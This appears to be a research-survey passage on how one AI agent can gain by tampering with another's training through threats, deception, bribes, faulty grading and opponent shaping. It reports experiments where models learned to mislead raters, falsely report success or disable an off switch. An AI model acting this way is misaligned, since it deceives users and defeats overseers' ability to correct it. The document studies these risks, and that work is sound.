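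M would get even more by forcing T's trainer to lie, but only if T believed the lie. In the forum version of the example, every player sees what the others do. If T knows about the threat, it knows that its trainer would say "type 1" regardless of what she wanted, so it should ignore her, and the forced lie has the same effect as silence.

The threat works only because M can commit to it. If T's trainer defied M, carrying out the threat would lower M's payoff from 90 to 0, so without a commitment she could safely ignore it. Committing is also risky, because if the trainer gives in with probability $p$, M's expected payoff is $122p$, which is more than 90 only if $p$ is above about 0.74.

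### Threats, poison and bribes

In the forum version, Ward and colleagues have M poison T's trainer so that she gives no feedback. The published version uses a threat instead, which has the same effect on T but, unlike the poisoning, is a form of coercion.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, distinguish three ways for one AI agent to steer another. Persuasion gives the target information, arguments or framings that it uses in its reasoning. Deception introduces false information. Coercion changes the incentives for the target's options by threatening and imposing penalties. These definitions apply equally well to humans, and the threat to destroy the vaccines is clearly coercion. Poison does not fit any of the three because it does not act through the trainer's reasoning.

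Whether the threat is also "manipulation" depends on the definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that existing definitions draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Some of these definitions use covertness to distinguish manipulation from coercion and persuasion, so an open threat is not manipulation under them. It does count under Ward and colleagues' 2022 definition, since T's trainer ends up worse off.

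The poison is tampering without coercion, while the threat is both tampering and coercion. The threat counts as tampering because it keeps trainers silent whatever they prefer, and T's designer assumed that they would state their preferences. It would not be tampering if the designer had planned for threats, for instance by giving trainers a secret signal to use under duress, because silence accompanied by that signal would still be within the intended range.

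M could also pay T's trainer to stay silent. In the example, M gains 32 and the trainer loses 22, so if they could transfer payoffs, a payment of 27 would leave each better off by 5. If T works for her, she may reasonably accept. If she is a rater hired by T's developer, the developer bears the loss, and a definition based only on harm to the rater would not count M's payment as wrong.

### The shared value prior

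Ward and colleagues propose to weaken M's motive by building an assumption into how it learns. The shared value prior of Ward and colleagues states that the two trainers' preferences are close:

$$\|\theta_M - \theta_T\| < \epsilon.$$

Given this assumption, whatever T's trainer says is also evidence about what M's own trainer wants. Silencing T's trainer would give M influence but deprive it of that evidence, so M will prefer to listen if the evidence is worth more than the influence.

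They give 1/18 as a bound on $\epsilon$ for the vaccine game, which follows from the payoffs. Suppose M's trainer favours type 1 and T's trainer favours type 2, so that $\theta_T < 1/2 < \theta_M$. If the two weights differ by less than 1/18, then

$$\theta_M < \theta_T + \tfrac{1}{18} < \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{18} = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

Ninety vaccines of type 1 are then worth less than 90 × 5/9 = 50 to M's trainer, and 50 of each type are worth exactly 50. The same holds for T's trainer and type 2. If M heard only its own trainer's statement, it would know only that $\theta_M$ is above one half, and would make 90 of type 1. If it also hears T's trainer disagree, it can conclude that its own trainer is almost indifferent between the two types, and it makes 50 of each.

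If the two weights are within 1/18 of each other, M can be certain that 50 of each is better. If M acts on its average estimate, it would switch to 50 of each under a looser limit. Suppose all pairs of weights within $\epsilon$ of each other are equally likely. M's average estimate after a disagreement is then $1/2 + \epsilon/3$, so 50 of each is the better choice for any $\epsilon$ below 1/6.

But the information is worth little in this game. Switching to 50 of each improves the value of M's own output by at most 5. With $\epsilon$ at 1/18 and all allowed pairs equally likely, the trainers disagree in only one case in 35, so listening to T's trainer is worth about 0.1 on average. Ward and colleagues warn that influencing the target may be worth more than getting information from her.

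A second effect, which Ward and colleagues do not emphasise, is much stronger. If the trainers actually want nearly the same thing, M benefits when T learns what its trainer wants. Suppose both trainers put a weight of 0.8 on type 1. If T's trainer speaks, T makes 90 of type 1, which are worth 72 to M's team. If she stays silent, T makes 50 of each type, worth 50. M would therefore lose 22 by silencing her, even if it had nothing to learn from her. M no longer has this reason to let her speak if T uses the shared value prior too, because T would then infer its trainer's preference from what M's trainer said and make 90 of type 1 anyway.

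### Does the benefit last?

The first of several drawbacks that Ward and colleagues list is that M has less reason to listen as it becomes more certain about its own reward. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on their informal summary. He called the prior a temporary solution at best, since M will eventually learn as much as it can about its reward and then start manipulating T's trainer. He was also wary of building a possibly false assumption into an agent, especially for a temporary benefit.

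Ward agreed that false assumptions are dangerous and was not sure he endorsed the prior himself. He still thought it was the right type of solution, because it changes the training environment in a way that should encourage cooperation. He suggested keeping M uncertain for longer, which might happen if trainers are unsure of their own preferences or if those preferences change over time. He also found it hard to think of a more robust solution.

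The vaccine game suggests that Shah's objection depends on whether the assumption is true. If the two trainers want nearly the same thing, M still loses 22 by silencing T's trainer even after M knows its own reward exactly, provided T does not use the prior. If the trainers want different things, the prior deters M only while M believes it. Once M learns that its own trainer puts a weight of 0.8 on type 1 and T's trainer puts 0.2 on it, M again gains 32 by silencing T's trainer.

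Uncertainty alone would not stop M either. Suppose M knows nothing about its own reward and the two trainers' preferences are unrelated. If T's trainer speaks, T makes 90 of a type that M's trainer is as likely to dislike as to like, which is worth 45 to M on average. If she stays silent, T makes 50 of each type, which is worth 50. M therefore gains 5 on average from her silence, even though it doesn't know what its own trainer wants. Ward's suggestion works only if M stays uncertain and keeps believing that T's trainer can tell it something about its own reward.

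Ward and colleagues also argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior, because an assistant that learns from more people serves its own user better. They claim this only for cases where the prior is correct. If it is false, a designer who adopts it alone lowers their own team's payoff. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and no threats, M would wrongly infer from the trainers' disagreement that its own trainer is almost indifferent, and would make 50 of each. M's team would get 68 instead of 90, and T's team would get 122. If both assistants made the same mistake, each team would get 100, more than the 90 they get without the prior. But each designer could then raise their own team's payoff to 122 by dropping the prior.

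The prior has two further drawbacks. First, it makes what M can learn through manipulation more valuable to M. Suppose M threatens to destroy only a quarter of the vaccines if T's trainer speaks, and T makes 50 of each when it hears nothing. A trainer with $\theta_T = 0.1$ gets 67.5 by speaking and 59 by staying silent, so she speaks. One with $\theta_T = 0.4$ gets 67.5 by speaking and 86 by staying silent, so she stays silent. M learns something about her preferences in either case. Second, the prior could lead M to keep interrogating her to extract as much information as possible, which Ward and colleagues describe as using her as an "information pump".

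### What an observer can learn from a manipulated person

The informal summary by Ward and colleagues also contains a theorem about what manipulation does to the evidence. Write $h$ for a person with reward function $R_h$, and $m(h)$ for the policy that an observer sees her follow under M's influence. The theorem has two premises:

1. M can manipulate $h$ arbitrarily, so the observer sees $m(h)$.
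2. M is indifferent about which people it maps to which policies, so that $m(h)$ stays the same when $h$ changes.

Her observed behaviour carries no information about $R_h$, because the observer sees only $m(h)$, and $m(h)$ does not change when $R_h$ changes.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Saying that the policy stays the same whatever the person wants is almost saying that it reveals nothing about what she wants. The premise also conflates two conditions. An M that is indifferent between mappings might choose one that leaves everybody's behaviour unchanged, and an observer who knew this could learn the person's reward as usual. Indifference makes behaviour uninformative only under a further assumption about what the observer knows. For example, suppose a person prefers either type 1 or type 2, and M is equally likely to leave her statement alone or to reverse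 it. She is then equally likely to say "type 1" whichever she prefers, so an observer who cannot tell which of these M did learns nothing.

The full threat in the vaccine game meets the second premise as stated, because T's trainer stays silent whatever she prefers. T therefore keeps its initial estimate.

Ward and colleagues remark that manipulation need not take place, as long as the observer does not know whether it has. This is too strong for an observer who can assign a probability to manipulation, because the trainer's feedback can still be informative, though less so. Suppose a trainer is equally likely to prefer either type, and there is a 50% chance that M has forced her to say "type 2". If she says "type 1", she certainly prefers type 1, and if she says "type 2", she prefers type 2 with probability 2/3.

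As a corollary, they note that an observer can learn something if the second premise fails and the observer knows the mapping. *Human Control* (2023) uses a small game to show why this knowledge matters. An operator prefers option 0, 1 or 2 and reports her preference to an assistant, which can manipulate her first. In one version, manipulation raises the reported number by one, with 2 becoming 0. In another, it does not affect the report. An assistant that knows which version it is in can recover the true preference from the report. If it does not know, its policy depends on how probable it considers each version, and the assistance-game approach cannot do well in both. The manipulator in this game is the operator's own assistant, but T faces the same problem if M distorts what T's trainer says.

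### Experiments with raters

Experiments have tested parts of the path from M to T's behaviour. The best supported part is that models learn to influence the people who rate them. An early case is the robot gripper that hid an object from the camera. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the gripper's reward came from people who watched it from a single angle, and that its position fooled them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training language models on people's ratings. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. The researchers also trained models on a reward that was always correct, for example by checking programs against a full set of tests. These models gave more correct answers, but human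 approval rose only slightly or fell.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbots started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. Language models simulated the users' ratings, and most settings used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this as well. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Harmful behaviour of this kind emerged within a few rounds of training.

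In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, and only some of them rewarded it for encouraging these urges. Even when such users made up 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their urges, while behaving properly with everyone else. Mixing safety data into the training did little to stop this. Using language models to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

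If M had a reason to influence T's trainers, it might likewise learn to pick out the most susceptible ones. But Williams and colleagues' chatbot was rewarded in the same conversation in which it influenced the user, whereas M would gain only after T had learned from the altered feedback and changed its behaviour. Training that scores M one conversation at a time would give it no signal about that gain.

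A model can also sway ratings of something it did not produce. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that GPT-4o's rationales about how plausible answers to questions were systematically shifted human annotators' ratings. The researchers had first run a small study to choose the model whose rationales people would find most convincing. M would be in a similar position if it could comment on T's answers before T's trainers rated them.

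Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if somebody altered their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, selected the better one, and explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many wrote a justification for the response they had rejected. Wu made the swaps, so the study doesn't show whether a model would try this, but it suggests that T's trainers would be a weak safeguard if M could alter their recorded choices.

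Wu also measured how many altered labels it takes to damage a reward model. Reversing a random 16% of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal in a small model, and halving it in a larger model took 33%. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on pairs of responses by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most developers. Reversing the labels on the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing those on the clearest ones. In the smaller model, reversing the closest 30% flipped 40% of the reward model's preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest 30%.

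M would not need to ruin the whole signal to make only one change in T's behaviour. *RSI Control* (2026) found that AI agents instructed to sabotage another model's training could often plant a hidden preference in its reward model, though they did this without influencing any human trainer.

If M's reward depended on changing a trainer's mind, ordinary training might well teach it to be dishonest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, and rewarded them only for moving a juror towards conviction. Training greatly increased their use of misaligned strategies, including fabricating evidence, especially when the juror was hard to persuade. The juror was another language model, so the size of the effect on people remains unknown.

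No published experiment seems to test the two-assistant case itself, in which one assistant influences the person who trains another in order to change what the other does. The nearest result concerns models that affect each other's training without any strategy. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that developers repeatedly retrain on a mixture of real data, outputs from both models, and outputs that people have selected. When people choose among $K$ outputs, they pick output $o_s$ with probability

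$$\frac{e^{r(o_s)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r(o_k)}},$$

where $r$ measures how much they like it. Earlier work had shown that such selection gradually brings a single model into line with people's preferences. With two models, selection for one also changes the data that the other learns from, and the effect can return to the first model in the next round. Zhang and colleagues show that more human selection for one model can therefore leave it less aligned in the long run, and they derive conditions under which this happens.

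People's feedback on one model can thus change another model's behaviour even when shared training data is the only link between them. In the vaccine game, M causes such a change deliberately, but neither model in Zhang and colleagues' system chooses its outputs to influence the other.

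## Which training setups create the incentive

A model whose outputs reach another model's training data has a way to influence it, but ordinary training will teach the model to use that influence only if doing so raises its own score. Two questions help to tell whether it can:

- Can M's actions reach T's reward function, observations or trainers while T is learning or acting?
- Does M's score depend on what T does afterwards?

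If either answer is no, M gains nothing through T's behaviour. If both are yes, M may have an incentive to tamper, and its size depends on what M gives up to tamper and how strongly T responds. This test is an inference from the path from M's decision through T's channel and T's decision to M's utility, not a published criterion.

The answer to the second question depends partly on when M benefits. M's ordinary score usually includes the benefit of giving another agent a false observation, but it includes the benefit of changing that agent's reward or feedback only if it covers later episodes.

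| Setup | Can M reach T's channel? | Does M's score depend on what T does afterwards? | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum self-play | Only if moves in the game can affect sensors, messages or scoring | Yes, M gains what T loses | To mislead T within a game |
| Independent learners with partly conflicting goals | Often, through messages and shared resources | Yes | To steer T where their goals conflict |
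| Team with a correct common reward | Often | Yes, but M gains only if the team does | None, if T uses accurate information well |
| Team with a faulty shared reward channel | Yes, it is also M's channel | It need not | To tamper for M's own reward, which also alters T's |
| Frozen opponent | Only what T observes | Yes, if they share a task | To mislead T, but not to retrain it |
| Proposer and solver | Yes, by design | Yes, if M's score uses T's results | To write faulty problems or answer keys |
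| Grader scored against fixed labels | Yes, by design | No | None |
| Models that grade each other | Yes, by design | Yes, T's grades are M's reward | To trade grades |

### Opponents and partners with their own goals

In zero-sum self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, so anything that makes T play worse helps M. In board games such as Go, M has no channel to corrupt. But in a simulated battle where units rely on sensors, jamming a sensor may win games, and if it does, training reinforces it like any other winning move. The copy on the other side learns to jam as well. If both sides are the same network, though, M has no reason to spoil T's later training, because that would make M worse too.

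Agents with partly conflicting goals can gain from each other as well as lose. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on three two-player games of this kind. In one, the players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. Suppose ten hats are worth 10 each to M and 1 each to T, and ten books are worth 1 each to M and 10 each to T. If M claims only the hats and T only the books, each gets 100. If M claims everything and T still claims only the books, M gets all the hats and half the books, for a total of 105, while T gets 50. If both claim everything, each gets 55.

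These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Piche and colleagues first trained the models with standard reinforcement learning, in which each model treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. In all three games, the models' rewards converged to the level of greedy play.

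Another of the games, Trust-and-Split, gives M access to T's observation channel. Each player privately receives a rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much it values some coins, and sends one message before both propose a split. Until the hands become public at the end of the round, T depends on M's message to learn about M's hand. M can gain by misstating its hand if T believes the message. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the game's rules require honest messages.

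Agents can also disrupt each other's channels unintentionally. Piche and colleagues cite web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and took some of the sites down, which cut off every other visitor too.

### Teams with a common reward

When all agents receive the same reward and a program computes it correctly, M gains from T's behaviour only when the team does better. Suppose M and T are robots that each receive a reward of 1 for every parcel either delivers. If M blinds T's camera and T delivers three fewer parcels, M loses 3 in reward.

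M may still have a reason to mislead a teammate that responds badly to accurate information. Suppose T brakes only when M reports an obstacle within 5 metres, although braking at 8 metres would be safer. M can then help the team by reporting 5 metres when the true distance is 8. This reason disappears once T learns to brake at 8 metres.

The situation is different if the robots' shared reward channel is faulty, for example if the scanner that counts parcels also counts a barcode that M waves in front of it. Each wave rewards both robots, so M can't tamper with its own reward without also tampering with the other robot's. As with the warehouse robots that shared a camera, M would do this even if it worked alone.

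M's tampering may change T's behaviour anyway. If the false deliveries add to the count, T's reward still rises by 1 for each parcel it delivers. But if the counter stops at 50 an hour and M can reach 50 by itself, T receives the same reward whatever it does, and training no longer gives it a reason to deliver anything.

When only one agent receives the team's total reward, the others keep any reason they had to mislead it, because their scores still depend only on their own payoffs. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, considered a prisoner's dilemma in which one player received the sum of both players' payoffs. In equilibrium, that player cooperated and the other defected.

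### Opponents that no longer train

Once T's training is over, M can still gain by changing what T observes, and M can learn to do so through ordinary training because T reacts at once. Piche and colleagues found that agents trained by standard reinforcement learning could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a large language model set to low reasoning effort, because it cooperated too readily. They also report that a model trained by a different method resisted exploitation by a greedy learner trained against it, so a fixed opponent is not always exploitable.

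A model with fixed parameters can also learn by adapting to what it has seen so far in an episode, which is called in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects agents that play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma together. They first trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies without telling it which one it faced. The agent learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the episode and adapt to it.

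They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit T's tendency to adapt through extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for T while keeping the larger share of the reward. When Weis and colleagues trained two such extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of learners and fixed strategies also learned to cooperate, but those trained only against another learner learned to defect.

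T adapted within M's episode, so M could learn to exploit that adaptation without any special calculation of how T learns. In-context learning may also give M a reason to tamper with the reward channel of a frozen model. If T is a language model that reads its current score in its prompt and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, M can influence T by altering the displayed score, even though nobody is training T.

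### Proposers, solvers and graders

In proposer-solver training, one model writes problems and another learns by solving them. The proposer, M, chooses what the solver, T, observes. If M also writes the answer key, it helps to determine T's reward. Designers want problems that are neither trivial nor impossible, so they might base M's score on the share $p$ of problems that T solves:

$$\text{M's score} = 4p(1-p).$$

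This score reaches its maximum of 1 when T solves half the problems. M can get this score by finding problems at the edge of T's ability. It can also write questions with two plausible answers and pick the official answer at random. T is then right half the time whatever it learns, so M gets the full score. As T improves, M has to work harder to find honest problems that T solves half the time, but T never gets better at the random ones.

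Rewarding M for T's improvement can give M an incentive to damage T first. Suppose honest teaching would raise T's test score from 60% to 70%, a gain of 10 points. M could instead teach T an error that lowers its score to 40%, then correct the error so that T ends at 70%. If M receives credit for rises but no penalty for falls, it is rewarded for 30 points instead of 10. If falls count too, the total is −20 + 30 = 10, the same as for honest teaching.

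A grader M produces the reward that T trains on, so it always has access to T's reward channel. Whether M gains from giving false grades depends on how M itself is scored. If developers score M by how well its grades match labels that people wrote beforehand, T's later behaviour has no effect on M's score. But if two models grade each other and the developers will keep only the better one, M gains by giving T's good answers low grades, because T then learns to avoid such answers.

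Models that grade each other could also learn to trade grades. Suppose two models, M and T, are each rewarded with the grade the other gives, between 0 and 1, and honest grading would give each an average of 0.6. M could give T a 1 whenever T's last grade for M was a 1, and a 0 otherwise. If T learns that generous grading brings it higher grades, both models end up with a 1 for every answer, good or bad. M then gains 0.4 per answer compared with honest grading, but this gives M an incentive only if its score includes grades it receives after T has learned.

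The same reasoning applies to models that supply training data for each other, as in the system that Zhang and colleagues analysed. A model M that supplies data to another model T has an incentive to distort it only if M is rewarded for what T does as a result, for instance if M is later rewarded whenever T accepts its recommendations.

### Calculating the other agent's next update

Some algorithms are designed to find gains that appear only after T has learned. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping, although the other agent need not be an opponent. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first widely used method, LOLA. The two agents have policy parameters $\theta_M$ and $\theta_T$ and expected returns $V^M$ and $V^T$. The symbol $\nabla$ denotes a gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes as the parameters change.

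An ordinary learner treats T's parameters as fixed and moves its own in the direction that increases $V^M$. LOLA assumes instead that T is about to take such a step itself:

$$\Delta\theta_T = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_T} V^T(\theta_M, \theta_T).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of T's step. The step depends on $\theta_M$, because M's actions affect T's rewards. M then tries to increase its return after T's step, which is approximately

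$$V^M(\theta_M, \theta_T + \Delta\theta_T) \approx V^M(\theta_M, \theta_T) + (\Delta\theta_T)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_T} V^M(\theta_M, \theta_T).$$

Differentiating with respect to M's own parameters gives M's update, where $\delta$ is the size of M's step:

$$\delta\, \nabla_{\theta_M} V^M + \delta\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta_T} V^M\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_M} \nabla_{\theta_T} V^T.$$

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary learner's update. In the part after it, M's gradient passes through T's update, and the two factors correspond to the two questions about a setup. $\nabla_{\theta_M}\nabla_{\theta_T} V^T$ measures how M's policy changes what T learns, and $\nabla_{\theta_T} V^M$ measures how much M's return depends on what T does afterwards. If either factor is zero, M gains nothing from shaping T.

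The game with one reward parameter shows how the calculation would apply to tampering. Let $x$ be the probability that M sets T's parameter to B, and let $p$ be the probability that T, which cannot see the parameter, plays B. M's expected payoff is $1 + 2p - x$, and T's is $xp + (1-x)(1-p)$. Increasing $x$ lowers M's payoff directly at a rate of 1. It also increases the change in $p$ at T's next step, at a rate of $2\eta$, and each unit of $p$ is worth 2 to M. The net effect is

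$$-1 + 2 \times 2\eta = 4\eta - 1.$$

M therefore learns to tamper only if T's learning rate $\eta$ is above 1/4. With $\eta = 0.1$, the result is −0.6, so M learns not to tamper. If M looked three updates ahead at this rate while keeping $x$ fixed, the result would be −1 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.2, and M would learn to tamper.

Foerster and colleagues' agents could influence each other only through permitted moves in the game, not by altering anyone's reward function, and both agents often benefited. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. In 81% of runs, the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's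 last move.

When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner averaged −1.54. The ordinary learner scored lower than the LOLA agent, but higher than the −1.99 it got against another ordinary learner.

LOLA needs access to T's parameters or an estimate of them from T's behaviour. In a more complex game where agents collect coloured coins and harm each other by taking the wrong colour, LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them.

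The method also assumes that T is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each LOLA agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. It proposes a correction. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) and *LOQA* (2024) offer other alternatives. LOQA influences T through estimates of how T values its actions rather than through T's parameters.

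### Shaping over longer periods and in language models

Other successors treat many of T's updates as one long game and use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise M's total return over that game. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, play episodes of 20 rounds. T updates its parameters after every episode, while M updates only after a trial of five episodes, using its total reward from the trial. M's prompt includes a count of past outcomes.

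In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners learned to defect and got 1.00 each per round. When M was a shaper, it got 3.96 and T got 0.10, although T could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. M cooperated often at first, then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept T cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which a player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random, M got 0.99 and T got −0.99.

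The same method benefited both players in a stag hunt, where hunting a stag together brings a higher reward than hunting hares but fails if only one player tries. The players averaged 1.30 each without a shaper and 3.96 each with one. Garcia Segura and colleagues used only one small model, and each action was a single word or letter, so the experiment doesn't show what shapers could do in free conversation.

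Piche and colleagues trained language models with another successor, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent expected. Write $A^M_t$ and $A^T_t$ for the two agents' advantages at step $t$. M learns from the adjusted advantage

$$A^M_t + \beta\gamma\, A^T_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^M_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment and $\gamma$ gives less weight to older steps. If M has done well recently, the sum is positive, and M learns to favour actions that benefit T. If M has done badly, it learns to favour actions that harm T. This produces a kind of reciprocity without calculating T's update directly. M needs T's advantages during training, but not once it is in use.

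Piche and colleagues report that the resulting models achieved higher joint payoffs than models given standard training in all three games, and resisted exploitation by greedy agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version for more than two agents to study investment policy. However, in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) left Advantage Alignment and LOQA out of a tournament of such methods because their reproductions of these two methods failed checks against the original results.

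Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, has no access to T's parameters, policy or rewards when in use. It learns a rule for updating M's policy by maximising M's return over a "lifetime" of many matches, during which T also learns. When M played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against T, an ordinary learner, both players at first cooperated in about half the rounds. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, T cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and M in 16.4%.

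When the researchers repeated the experiment with M using its final policy from the first match onwards, T cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. M's influence therefore came from how its policy changed over time, so an inspector who examined only the final policy would miss it. By contrast, two copies of DUOS playing each other cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end. DUOS failed to learn shaping in the coin game, where its rule ended up almost identical to an ordinary learner's. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the limited form of the rule they used there.

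### Learning what to pay another agent

In LOLA, M changes T's rewards through its ordinary moves. Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives M a separate function $r_\eta$ that decides how much to pay T for each action. Here $\eta$ stands for the function's adjustable parameters, not the size of T's step. T receives its usual reward plus M's payment and then updates its policy:

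$$\hat\theta_T = \theta_T + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_T} \log \pi_T(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t(\eta).$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the size of T's step and $G_t(\eta)$ is T's total reward from step $t$ onwards, including payments. A larger payment after an action therefore makes T more likely to repeat it. Both agents then play another episode with T's new policy, and M works out how its payments affected its own return $J^M$ in that episode:

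$$\nabla_\eta J^M = \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta_T\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_T} J^M.$$

M's gradient again passes through T's update. The factor $\nabla_\eta \hat\theta_T$ measures how the rewards M gives T changed T's policy, and $\nabla_{\hat\theta_T} J^M$ measures how T's new policy affects M's return. Unlike LOLA, LIO measures the effect after T has updated. M also subtracts a penalty for the rewards it gives, weighted by $\alpha$.

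A simplified version of the Escape Room shows how M weighs benefit against cost. Suppose T pulls the lever with probability $p$, and M pays it $r$ for each pull. T's expected reward is $p(r-1)$, so its next step changes $p$ by $\beta(r-1)$. Increasing $r$ by one unit raises the new $p$ by $\beta$, which is worth $10\beta$ to M. It also adds $\alpha p$ to the cost, so M raises the payment as long as

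$$10\beta > \alpha p.$$

At first T rarely pulls the lever, so offering a reward for it costs M little.

Yang and colleagues ran the full game 20 times. In the two-player version, LIO agents reached a joint return close to the maximum of 9 (10 for the agent that leaves, minus 1 for the agent that pulls the lever). In the three-player version, where two must pull, they came close to the maximum of 8. The agents could also learn without direct access to each other's parameters, though more slowly. In both versions, every agent could give rewards to the others, and all used the same method.

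The result was less balanced when only one agent could reward the other. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the same prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used. The LIO agent learned to defect while rewarding the other agent for cooperating, and their joint reward from the game was close to −3. This is better than the −4 from mutual defection, but the ordinary learner's own reward from the game falls from −2 to −3. The LIO agent has to add more than 1 to make cooperating worthwhile for the ordinary learner, which therefore receives more reward in total but less of the reward the game was meant to give it.

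These rewards are permitted, but the calculation would be the same if M could edit T's reward function without permission. Yang and colleagues call it an open question how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others, and suggest connecting their method with research on reward tampering.

*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (2025) examines whether self-interested learners can reach the best total outcome through payments between them. The agents are arranged in a tree. Each agent receives a recommended action and an offer of payment from the agent above it, chooses an action, and makes similar offers to the agents below.

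The closest recent example with language models uses a reward that researchers set rather than one that an agent learned to give. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents need information from each other to complete tasks but gain nothing by sharing it. When the researchers added a reward for sharing, even a self-interested agent had reason to share, and models responded to requests more often. There seems to be no published experiment in which language models learn to reward each other through a calculation like LIO's.

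### The learning rule matters too

Two agents with the same environment and rewards can learn different incentives because their training methods optimise different things. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed this for a single agent whose supervisor sometimes overrides its actions.

In Langlois and Everitt's test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and every run of a given algorithm produced the same policy. The rewards below leave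 out the 10% of episodes in which the environment reverses the agent's first choice.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

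Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they bring. A policy that behaves well in simulation avoids the supervisor's intervention, so this method learned to mislead the supervisor. Q-learning estimates the value of an action $a$ in state $s$ by assuming that the agent will be free to take the best action afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

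This formula does not include the supervisor's interventions. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if nobody overrode the agent, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. The agent therefore has no incentive to avoid being overridden, even when overrides reduce its reward. Virtual Sarsa behaves the same way. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but not for one in the current step.

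Langlois and Everitt studied only one learner, so applying their results to tampering with another agent is an inference. In the version of the parameter game where M commits first and T then trains, M learns to tamper if its training method tries whole policies and lets T adapt fully to each before measuring M's payoff. If M instead uses Q-learning on single episodes, it compares its actions while T's policy stays the same, so tampering only lowers its payoff and M learns not to do it.

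Choosing an algorithm that ignores such effects has drawbacks. In another test, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while the other two algorithms avoided it. In a test with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, but the other two learned to disable it. No algorithm behaved as designers would want in both tests.

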